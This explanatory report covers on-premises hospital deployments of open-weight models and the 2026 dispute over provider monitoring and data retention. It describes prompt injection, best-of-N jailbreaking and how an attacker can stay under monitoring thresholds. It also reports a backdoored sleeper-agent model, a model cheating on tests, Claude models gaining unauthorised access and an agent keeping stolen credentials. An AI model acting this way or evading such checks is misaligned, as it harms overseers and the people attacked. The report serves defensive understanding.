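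Open-weight models may also be weaker at office work. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the best closed models did well on them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), however, reports that both kinds of model can do tasks that take less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and Epoch AI's test was small, so neither result is conclusive for a hospital or a law firm.

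Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compared 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or very similar material. Old tests also become less informative as models learn to answer nearly everything correctly. On one set of four, SemiAnalysis scored DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5, a gap too small to show much about how they compare on harder work.

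A local model can do a narrow task with almost no loss of performance, as when a small model learned to sort reports of head scans. But if only the newest models can do a task, a local model that is three months behind can't do it at all. The only good way to find out how a local model compares is to run it and a hosted model on invented or public examples that resemble the real work.

An organisation's own delays add to the lag between open-weight models and the leading proprietary ones. The hospital in Sapporo uses Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so the hospital's model was about ten months behind when it entered service in September 2026.

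### How big a machine

A model runs well only if its weights fit into the memory of the graphics chips. The basic formula is:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers usually publish models with each parameter stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits (2, 1 or half a byte). Storing parameters in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but loses some accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1, the model that Bonn chose, has 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights take up about 336 gigabytes (GB). Bonn's server has eight chips with 80 GB each, 640 GB in all, which leaves about 304 GB for working memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone would need 671 GB and wouldn't fit.

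The formula can give too low a figure. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) lists the actual file sizes of the three models that the Sapporo hospital considered.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Formula | Real size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,027 billion | 4 | 514 GB | 595 GB |
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 8 | 754 GB | 756 GB |
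| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 8 | 685 GB | 689 GB |

Kimi's files are 16% larger than the formula predicts, probably because its developer kept some parts of the model at higher precision. A buyer should therefore check the actual file size before ordering hardware.

Working memory mostly holds the intermediate numbers a model keeps for the text it has read so far, so the amount needed grows with the length of the documents and the number of people using the model at once. The Sapporo server has eight H200 chips with 1,128 GB of memory in total, and its working memory has room for 695,195 tokens. Sixteen people could use about 43,000 tokens each at the same time, enough for a fairly long report, but only two could use the model's full length of 262,144 tokens.

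Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so it runs much faster than its size suggests. It still needs enough memory for all its parameters, because the next token may require different ones.

The newest open models may not fit on such a server. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter its weights would need about 1,400 GB of memory. A hospital that wants to stay only three months behind may have to buy a second server, and one that buys a small machine will have a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best closed models within a year.

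### A trillion parameters in Sapporo

Hokkaido University Hospital runs its records system on a closed network and processes all patient data there. Its AI system, LLENS, therefore had to fit on one server inside that network. The team chose Kimi K2.6 partly because it was the only one of the three candidates that could read images, which the hospital needs for scanned referral letters. On the 2026 Japanese medical licensing exam, Kimi scored 480 out of 500, compared with 493 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which are now old models.

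LLENS is an agent that can, without help, search the hospital's manuals, run code in a sandbox (a sealed-off area with no outside connection), look at a chart it has drawn and hand over the finished file. Enda and colleagues wrote 13 work scenarios, such as grading the side effects of chemotherapy, and ran each four times to see whether the model used the parts of the system that the job required. In 12 scenarios it used all of them in every run. In the other, charting patients' falls, it sometimes handed over the chart without checking it and sometimes checked the chart but didn't hand it over.

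The test is good evidence that an open model can operate a fairly complicated set of tools. It did not check whether the answers were right, so it provides very little evidence about the quality of the model's work.

The team did measure accuracy in another test of 180 questions about medical fees, guidelines and hospital manuals. Kimi answered 97.2% correctly when it could search the documents itself, and 81.3% when it got ten passages from a single automatic search. Most of the difference came from questions that required filtering or counting, where the scores were 87.8% and 16.7%. The people who built the document collection also wrote the questions, so another hospital should expect a somewhat lower score. Still, the gap between the two methods suggests that the software around a local model can matter more than a few months of progress in the model itself.

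Kimi produces about 119 tokens a second for one user and 908 in total for 16 users. It starts answering a short request in a quarter of a second, but takes 42 seconds to read a request of about 246,000 tokens. Staff have used LLENS on the hospital's network since September 14, 2026. LLENS isn't connected to the electronic patient record yet, so staff have to export the data and attach it.

### Comparing the cost with a hosted service

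The comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which a $150,000 server replaces $900,000 a year of hosted use, is too favorable to local models. Their server has four A100 chips. Even with the 80 GB version of the chip, the server would have only 320 GB of memory, too little to run DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits. They planned for models of 7 to 30 billion parameters but compared the cost with the price of GPT-4o, a much more capable model. Their hospital would also need about 3,840 tokens a second, more than four times what LLENS produces.

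A server like the one in Sapporo makes for a fairer comparison. Suppose it costs $300,000, lasts five years and takes up half the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year. Suppose also that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that cooling and other parts double the chips' power use. The hosted service charges what Zhang and colleagues assumed, and each request has 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

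| Yearly cost | 100,000 requests a day | 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | $140,000 | $1,400 |
| Local: server | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Local: electricity | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Local: staff | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Local: total | $139,000 | $138,000 |

At 100,000 requests a day, the two cost about the same, and the server would be busy for around eight hours a day. At 1,000 requests a day, the local server costs almost a hundred times as much. In Bonn, 22 radiologists sent 40 requests in their busiest hour, so a single department's volume will usually be near the lower figure. Such a department would do better to share a server with the rest of the hospital or run a small model on a workstation.

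Agents can change this result, because they read and write far more text than a chat does. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 for each security task it could complete reliably. At that price, about 25 tasks a day would cost as much as the local server in the table. But GLM-5.2 did the same tasks for $6.12 each at its developer's prices. An organisation that only wants to save money should therefore try renting an open model before it buys hardware.

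### The Bonn installation

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn set out to let radiologists use a model on reports that still contained patients' names. A model's files and the many free programs that run it can contain hidden code, so the team assumed that something on the server might already be malicious and concentrated on preventing it from sending data out.

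It divided the system into three network zones:

1. The entry zone receives requests, and only from the hospital's own network.
2. The inner zone holds the chat program and the model. It has no gateway to any other network.
3. The exit zone is optional and handles the few connections that the system can't do without, such as checking a password against the hospital's staff directory. Each connection can reach only one fixed internal address.

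A firewall on the server blocks all other outbound traffic. A separate monitor keeps checking that the block works, and the system shuts itself down if a forbidden route out appears, for instance after a faulty update. Shutting down is the right choice for a tool that writes drafts, since radiologists can work without it for an afternoon, but the decision would be harder for software that patients depend on from minute to minute.

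The team also wrote automated tests that try to reach the public internet from inside and confirm that they can't. The system passed them all, and the monitor detected no outside connection during the pilot. Bonn has published the whole package, so other hospitals can use the same tests.

The technical work was only part of the job. Several bodies had to agree, and most of them had conditions:

- The board of directors approved the funding and allowed the system to run on clinical infrastructure.
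- The data protection officer wanted a written assessment of the data flows and safeguards, and limited the storage of chats to 30 days.
- The information security officer required a live audit and a separate document on the software, access controls and security measures.
- The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that the hospital would not collect usage statistics to monitor staff and that nobody would have to use the system.
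- The compliance department concluded that the hospital counts as a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act, and not as a provider. It required human oversight and a training course for every user. The login system turns away anyone who hasn't completed the course.

Most of these conditions would still apply if the hospital used a cloud model. Running the model locally made it easier to satisfy the data protection and security officers, but it didn't address the works council's concern, which was about the employer rather than an outside company.

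### What 22 radiologists reported

The pilot lasted one week in July 2025. The 22 participants, 17 of them still in training, could choose from ten ready-made prompts whenever they thought one would help.

The model typically took 3.1 seconds to start and then produced about 25 tokens a second, a fifth of the speed in Sapporo. Nowak and colleagues attribute the difference to the older server, whose chips exchange data slowly. A 500-token answer would take 20 seconds, plus the time DeepSeek-R1 takes to write out its reasoning first. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median ratings were 10 for stability, 9 for ease of use and 7 for speed. The server never had more than two requests at once, so the pilot is weak evidence of how it will perform now that more than 10,000 employees can use it.

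The radiologists also rated the output and reported critical errors, meaning invented, missing or wrong statements that could harm a patient if uncorrected. The table gives medians for quality and time saved, and its last column gives the number of radiologists who reported critical errors.

| Task | Users | Quality (0–10) | Minutes saved | Users who saw critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a report's conclusion | 16 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
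| Correcting and improving a report | 18 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Putting a CT report into a standard structure | 5 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Recommendations from guidelines | 10 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Drafting emails | 5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Correcting language | 13 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
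| Translation | 2 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 0 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks an existing text than when it has to produce something new. This is plausible, and the low rating for writing conclusions supports it, but the error counts support it only weakly. Improving a report also means reworking an existing text, and 2 of 18 users saw critical errors in that task, compared with 3 of 16 for writing conclusions. Translation got the best ratings, but only two people rated it.

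The real number of errors could be higher, because no independent experts checked the output, and a tired radiologist who doesn't notice that a finding is missing won't report it. The time saved depends on how long checking takes. Participants thought suggesting diagnosis codes was a promising use, for example, but said verifying the codes took about as long as looking them up.

### How local systems leak

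Many local systems have far fewer safeguards than Bonn's, and some don't even require a password. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But anyone who can reach it can use the model, so changing one setting can open it to the whole internet.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan for exposed Ollama servers that the security company ran with Censys, which maps the internet. SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 of them in 130 countries over 293 days, and 23,000 accounted for most of the activity (Arghire, 2026, *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*). Roughly half could do more than chat, such as run code or call other services. A stranger who found one of these might be able to reach whatever the model could reach.

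Other counts differ widely. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found just over 25,000 exposed servers in April 2026, including 3,550 in Germany, using Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. A one-day search will find fewer servers than a scan that lasts most of a year. None of these counts shows how many servers held anything confidential, and many of the servers probably belong to hobbyists. An organisation would benefit from scanning its own addresses from outside, because an employee may have set up a server that the security team doesn't know about.

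The software that serves the model can also have flaws. On May 5, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that it called Bleeding Llama. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that an attacker could use three requests, without a password, to make the server return pieces of its memory, which could include passwords for other services and other users' conversations. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet.

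Ollama's developers had released a fix on February 25, ten weeks before Cyera's announcement, so anyone who installed updates promptly was safe by then. Delaying updates is becoming more dangerous, because AI can use a fix to work out how to attack software that doesn't have it yet. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published source code of Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The same method should work on the programs that run local models.

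A server isolated from the internet is harder to attack, but it also gets its updates late. Isolation doesn't stop an intruder already on the hospital's network or an employee with bad intentions, since both can reach the entry zone.

Installing a local system creates a further risk through its chat logs. A hospital's secrets were previously spread over many records, each with its own access rules, but the logs gather the passages doctors found most difficult, and their questions about them, in one database. The hospital's own administrators are the people most able to read it, and an employee who is also a patient may mind that more than having an engineer at a distant company read it. LLENS keeps a record of conversations and a permanent folder of files for each user. Bonn's 30-day limit is a sensible response, though it also means the hospital can look back only 30 days if something goes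 wrong.

A local model also keeps its mistakes and outdated knowledge until somebody replaces it. Some of Bonn's prompts rely on guidelines from 2017 and 2019. When a guideline changes, somebody has to update the prompt and test it again. Even then, a model that learned the old version in training may mix the two up.

### Agents that can reach out

A model that only answers questions can't send data anywhere, but an agent can if its tools allow it. Suppose a law firm connects its local model to a web search. A lawyer asks about a planned takeover, and the agent searches for the names of both companies. The search provider then receives the most valuable fact in the firm's documents, which companies are involved, even though the documents themselves never leave the building.

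An attacker can also cause a leak through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read. Nowak and colleagues argue that the risk is lower for an agent that works only with internal clinical databases, because it processes trusted data. That is too optimistic for most hospitals, which receive referral letters, emails and scanned forms from outside every day and store them in those databases.

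Enda and colleagues are more careful. They accept that Kimi may follow instructions planted in an attachment, and they limit the damage it can do. The sandbox can reach the outside or the hospital network only through a few prepared connections. The model can't change the hospital's documents or see other users' files. The team also removed web search from the chat program and replaced the browser's speech recognition, which would have sent patients' voices to a cloud service. Buyers of a "local" product can easily overlook a feature like that.

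Anyone who adds a tool to a local agent should ask what the tool could send out if an attacker wrote the request. If it could send out a patient's record, the tool needs a fixed list of destinations or a person who approves each message.

### Can anyone trust the weights?

Many of the best open models are Chinese. In a timeline from October, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four important releases for 2026, all from China. The models in Sapporo and Bonn are also Chinese. Security officers often ask whether such a model could send their data to Beijing or give them bad answers. Isolating the model is very effective at keeping it from sending data out, but does almost nothing to prevent bad answers.

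Weights are numbers and can't open a network connection. A model that runs on a hospital's own server doesn't send data to its developer, unlike a chat service in China, which receives everything its users type. The risk of a leak comes from the programs around the weights. Files in some formats can run code when loaded, and a model may come with its own loading software. A buyer can choose a format that holds only numbers, check that the files match the developer's originals, and block outgoing network traffic, as Bonn did. These measures work equally well regardless of who made the model.

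Corrupted output is harder to deal with, because it arrives in the answers the user needs from the system. A model could pass every test and still misbehave when it sees a certain word or date. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Owning the weights doesn't help much, since nobody can reliably find such a trigger by inspecting them.

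In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests, but in up to 27% when the request mentioned a subject that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of the model's political training than deliberate sabotage. Either way, the flaws could harm an aid group for Tibetan refugees that used the code. For radiology reports in Bonn, the finding probably matters less than the ordinary errors in the pilot.

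A model can also be unreliable without any hidden purpose. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in some of the tests that the security company Irregular ran in October. An air gap wouldn't prevent a model from cheating on a task and presenting the result as honest work.

An organisation that distrusts Chinese models can choose an American one, but by Raschka's measure this adds about three months of lag. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2 as probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, so security teams choosing an American model at that time would have had to accept a weaker tool. American models aren't guaranteed to be trustworthy either. Attackers can plant text on the web that any developer might train on, and copies that strangers have compressed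 or retrained may differ from the original in ways that aren't clear from the name.

Checking the output is more useful, with the closest checks where a mistake would do the most damage. A hospital can compare suggested diagnosis codes with an official list. It can also give the same case to a second model from another developer, which is unlikely to share the same trigger, and have a person review any differences. It can repeat a request with the names of places and organisations changed to see whether the quality drops.

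Code written by a model needs special care because corrupted code can leak data when it runs. Suppose an isolated model writes a script for tidying up patient data, and an employee copies it to an ordinary office computer to run it. If the script contains a hidden command to upload the data, it can leak the data even though the model was isolated. Someone should review the script before it runs, and it should run on a machine that is also isolated.

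## Provider monitoring and the dispute over data retention

When an organisation runs open weights on its own servers, no provider can see what its staff or agents do with them. The provider of a hosted model can see how customers use it, and monitors that use to catch misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that it couldn't catch misuse of its strongest models well enough unless it stored customers' text for 30 days. The new rule affected the customers whose agreements ruled out storage.

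### How a provider catches misuse

Providers combine several methods, and some need more stored data than others.

1. Safety classifiers check each request and answer, and can block an exchange on the spot. They don't need stored text, so they also run under zero data retention (ZDR).
2. Account signals are facts about the customer, such as payment details, the number of requests, or a key that suddenly starts working from another country. OpenAI treats account details and usage statistics as "system data", separate from the customer content that ZDR keeps out of its logs.
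3. Cross-session monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts. The provider has to keep something from each request to do this, usually the text.
4. Human reviewers read flagged exchanges to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.
5. Once the provider is confident, it can ban accounts, warn victims and use what it has learned to train a new classifier.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a single team for this work, with specialists in policy, data science, engineering and threat intelligence.

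Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so after the requests are gone it can still count how often the classifiers flagged a customer.

### Patterns that single requests hide

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N jailbreaking" as an example of an attack that a provider can miss by looking at one request at a time. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

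1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts, so p is 0.005. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but variations on one prompt tend to fail together, so the real chance is probably lower. An attacker can make up for that with more attempts.

Any one of the 299 failures would be little cause for worry on its own, since it might come from a curious student. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for the same account failing 299 times at nearly the same request.

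A provider could detect Best-of-N jailbreaking without storing any text, simply by counting blocked requests, so the attack is a weaker argument for retention than it first appears. Stored text mainly helps the provider tell the attacker from a security company that set off the same classifier 299 times while analysing 299 different malicious files.

The text of conversations matters more when no single request triggers a classifier. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave Axios the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from an administrator doing her job, so the provider would have no blocked requests to count and would have to connect the two conversations.

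Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. That could be a short summary or a label instead of the full text, but whoever designs the summary has to guess which details will matter later.

How long the provider keeps data also matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period" without showing why that should be 30 days. Suppose monitoring raises an alert after 50 blocked attempts within 30 days. An attacker who makes 49 attempts a month stays below the limit and still has about a 22% chance of success each month. Monitoring slows this attacker a lot, but a longer window or a lower limit would slow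 them further.

### What monitoring has caught

Several cases that providers have published involve attackers who split up their work. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware author who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. He used each account for one conversation, made one small improvement to his program and abandoned the account. Because no single account had a useful history, OpenAI had to compare sign-up details or code across accounts to link them, and it could compare the code only if it had stored it.

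In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Three months later it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies broke their attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was running defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and took ten days to work out how far the campaign had gone.

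*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which an operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

It is unclear how much of this detection depended on stored text. The Chinese spies sent thousands of requests, often several a second, and that alone might have looked suspicious. But Anthropic also notified the organisations they had attacked, which it would have struggled to identify from request counts without the conversations. So stored text was probably most useful after the activity was first flagged, for working out what had happened.

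These reports also contain almost nothing about misuse by ZDR customers. Providers report misuse they noticed, and can describe it in detail only where they kept the text. ZDR customers are mostly businesses that the provider has approved. A bank, for example, is much less likely than an anonymous account to run an extortion campaign.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a better reason to monitor such businesses, which is that thieves steal their credentials. A thief using a bank's key looks like the bank, and each request may look ordinary. Agents can also cause harm that nobody intended. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In both situations the customer is a victim, or at least not the culprit, and would normally want to know.

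### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on June 9, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covers those models and any later ones Anthropic places in the same class. Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements remained valid for older models, but customers that wanted the new ones had to turn on data storage. On Microsoft's cloud, this meant setting up a separate subscription. Nothing changed for consumers, since Anthropic already stored their conversations.

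By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. If an automated system flags any of it, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many businesses objected to Anthropic holding the data at all, which these limits didn't address. A bank that adds a supplier with access to sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. Some firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers aren't among the people permitted. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5.

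The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI, keeps some of its questions private so that developers can't train on them. It chose not to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because the data retention rule would have exposed those questions. Anthropic promises not to train on business data without permission, but a testing body needs to convince people who don't trust the developer, and that is harder when the developer's servers hold a copy of the questions. The retention rule was meant to make the model safer, but in this case it also reduced outside scrutiny of the model.

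In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. It still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

### How the companies changed course

On August 19, about a week after Anthropic's risk report, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the requests. OpenAI mentioned that some recent models had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, an obvious reference to Anthropic.

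Anthropic's plan to soften its rule leaked the next day. On September 1 the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the stored text in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic had designed it with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR, and Anthropic later added Fable 5.2. The exemption covers their internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

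Anthropic called retention essential in August but began exempting customers from it in September. PYMNTS notes that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public, so commercial pressure probably played a part. The company could also reasonably think that the eligible customers were low-risk. Its real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but until the customers move to the new system, Anthropic has no stored text to search for patterns.

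The episode suggests that Anthropic was right in June that effective monitoring requires retaining data, but that the provider doesn't have to be the one who holds it. Anthropic conceded the latter with its redesign.

Neither system was in general use in early December. Anthropic's had reached its first customers by November 24, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Pogorelec describes it as a public beta in which eligible organisations receive instructions on how to start, and says support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come. OpenAI began rolling out its system to API customers in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consulting firm Convective. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR, according to The Next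 Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper in September. By late November, its developer documentation referred customers to an appendix of that paper, so the paper evidently exists.

### The two designs

The table compares Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP).

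| | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's cloud storage under ZDR; OpenAI's storage in another version |
| What goes into storage | Prompts and responses | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer; with this option on, OpenAI's key alone can't open a record |
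| What reads the text | Automated monitoring, run by Anthropic or by the cloud company | OpenAI's automated monitoring |
| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses | A full alert |
| What the developer learns | Not clear from Anthropic's public description | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

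Customers of EFS have to check their settings, because storage in the customer's own account, the customer's own encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options, all off by default. A hospital that turned on only the first would keep its records in its own account but might not have ruled out review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though the cloud company charges for storing and moving the data.

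The two systems differ in how much traffic they store. EFS seems to keep all of it for a time and search through it. According to Convective, PSP encrypts selected exchanges and keeps them in the customer's storage for 30 days, during which the customer must not delete them. OpenAI keeps an index of their locations.

Storing less is better for confidentiality, but it can leave out some of the related conversations that monitoring needs to connect. If neither of Houze's two conversations sets off a classifier, and the sampling rule keeps a random 5% of such exchanges, the chance that both are stored is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. OpenAI could greatly improve those odds by sampling whole sessions or having its classifier flag anything slightly odd, but it would then store more of its customers' ordinary work.

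They also differ in who can act on an alert. OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity and can use them to decide whether to restrict the customer. Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic also leaves the case to the customer, and it may keep less of the alert information than OpenAI does.

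PSP doesn't make ZDR permanent either, because OpenAI can still withdraw it from particular customers and store their content on its own infrastructure.

### Data used through Amazon Bedrock

Customers have received conflicting information about whether text leaves Amazon's systems when they use Anthropic's strongest models through Bedrock. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported around the start of September that Anthropic itself kept Fable 5 conversations on every platform. But Anthropic had told customers in July that data retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS", and its current help page has the same wording.

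The confusion is understandable, because the 30-day rule does apply on every platform and Amazon sells access to Claude in two ways. Anthropic handles the retained data on Claude Platform on AWS under the same controls as on its own service, while Amazon's systems hold the data on Bedrock.

The phrase "stays in AWS" does not specify who runs the checks on the data. According to Pogorelec's November report, under EFS Amazon operates the safeguards on Bedrock, and the entire data flow remains within Amazon's environment. Google does the same for the version of Claude that it manages. A customer that trusts Amazon but not Anthropic should therefore choose Bedrock over Claude Platform on AWS.

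### Software still has to read the text

Both companies promise that their staff can't read a customer's content, but their monitoring software must read it, wherever it is stored. A customer that holds the encryption key must let the software use that key, which makes the text readable on whichever machine does the checking. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described EFS as monitoring by "automated systems we provide to you".

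Like an enclave, this protects customers better against curious employees than against a government, which could order the company to change what the software looks for. An intruder who took over the monitoring software would also get access to the text that customers wanted to protect.

Customers can check some of this themselves. A bank that stores the records in its own cloud account can log each time the software reads them or uses the key, and it can review the resulting alerts, but it can't see what happens to the text in between. It could use attestation to verify which program is running, provided that an independent reviewer had read the code.

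OpenAI's Tetali lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the difficulties with such technical protections. Updates may be the hardest to reconcile with outside review, because detection software has to change whenever attackers change their methods, and an audit of last month's version is weak evidence about today's. Neither company had published an independent audit when it announced its design, and OpenAI's white paper does not count as one because OpenAI wrote it.

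### Alerts that reach the wrong person

How well it works to send alerts to the customer depends on who is misusing the model.

If a thief has stolen a company's key, the company is the best place to send the alert, because its staff know which projects are real and can replace the key. But this only helps if someone reads the alert promptly. Help Net Security points out that EFS customers now have to staff the alert queue. A large bank has people watching for security alerts all night, but a small clinic may not open the message until Monday.

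An employee who misuses the model is a harder case. The arrangement works if alerts go to a separate security team, unless the employee runs that team or can delete the alerts. Companies already face this problem with other kinds of insider fraud, and they usually address it by ensuring that no one person controls both the system and its logs.

The customer may also be the wrongdoer. A front company could apply for EFS, use the model to attack others and receive a notice each time the monitoring detected an attack, which would help it learn what to avoid. OpenAI's design is safer here because OpenAI also gets a signal and can cut the customer off. Anthropic can respond that it limits the system to eligible organisations and still blocks harmful requests in real time. For customers with temporary ZDR, Anthropic states that its usage policy and enforcement systems apply to all traffic and that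 it may withdraw the exemption for misuse.

That is a decent answer while the customers are well-known banks and retailers. It will get weaker as the system spreads, because Anthropic is also working to support other companies' products built on Claude. The customer that receives an alert may then be a software company that knows little about what its own customers are doing.

Neither design makes clear how a provider would detect an attacker who splits the work among keys stolen from several companies. Software that examines each customer's storage separately could miss the pattern, because no single customer's records contain it. Anthropic justified its June rule partly by the need to compare activity across accounts, so it should explain whether EFS can still do this when the accounts belong to different customers.

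False alarms create a different problem. Suppose a provider monitors 100,000 accounts, of which 10 are misusing the model. Its software catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other accounts.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing the model | 10 | 9 |
| Legitimate | 99,990 | About 100 |

Only about 8% of the alerts are real, even though the software is very accurate. A human reviewer who can read the text could clear most of the false ones in a few minutes each. If OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, it has much less evidence for deciding whether to restrict a customer.

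The customer can appeal and choose to share the relevant text with OpenAI. This is fair to a manufacturer whose agent triggered an alert during a routine security test. But if the disputed exchange contains a client's privileged letters, a law firm may not be allowed to share it, and could lose access to the model because it can't defend itself. Before relying on the model, such a firm should ask OpenAI what other evidence it would accept.

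### Legal demands for customer-held logs

Moving the records to the customer also moves some of the legal risk there. Plain ZDR protected customers from the 2025 preservation order, but with the new systems, prompts that would have disappeared can stay in the customer's own account for weeks.

Someone suing the customer can demand these records from the customer. Convective advises businesses to cover them in their own access and retention policies, which is sensible, because a company that believes it has "zero retention" may forget that the records exist. Once a lawsuit becomes likely, the company may also need to stop deleting them automatically.

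It is less clear whether somebody suing the provider could get the records. As under the CLOUD Act, much would depend on who controls them. An opponent could argue that OpenAI or Anthropic controls them because its software can open them. The provider could reply that its staff can't read them and that the customer can withdraw the key. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had addressed the question. The provider's reply seems stronger, but the answer might depend on how the keys work in a particular deployment.

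OpenAI's index is easier to obtain because OpenAI holds it. The index doesn't contain the text, but together with the alert categories it could show an opponent that a company's use of the model had raised a security alert on a particular day, and where to find the record. The company would then have to produce that record. Before turning the system on, the company should make sure it can find and decrypt its records without OpenAI's help.

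## Safety measures for models the provider cannot observe

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing let a provider look for misuse without holding its customers' text. Neither covers a downloaded open model or a licensed copy on an air-gapped system. How much this reduces safety depends on how effective monitoring was.

### The argument for monitoring

The case for keeping powerful models behind a monitored service has four premises:

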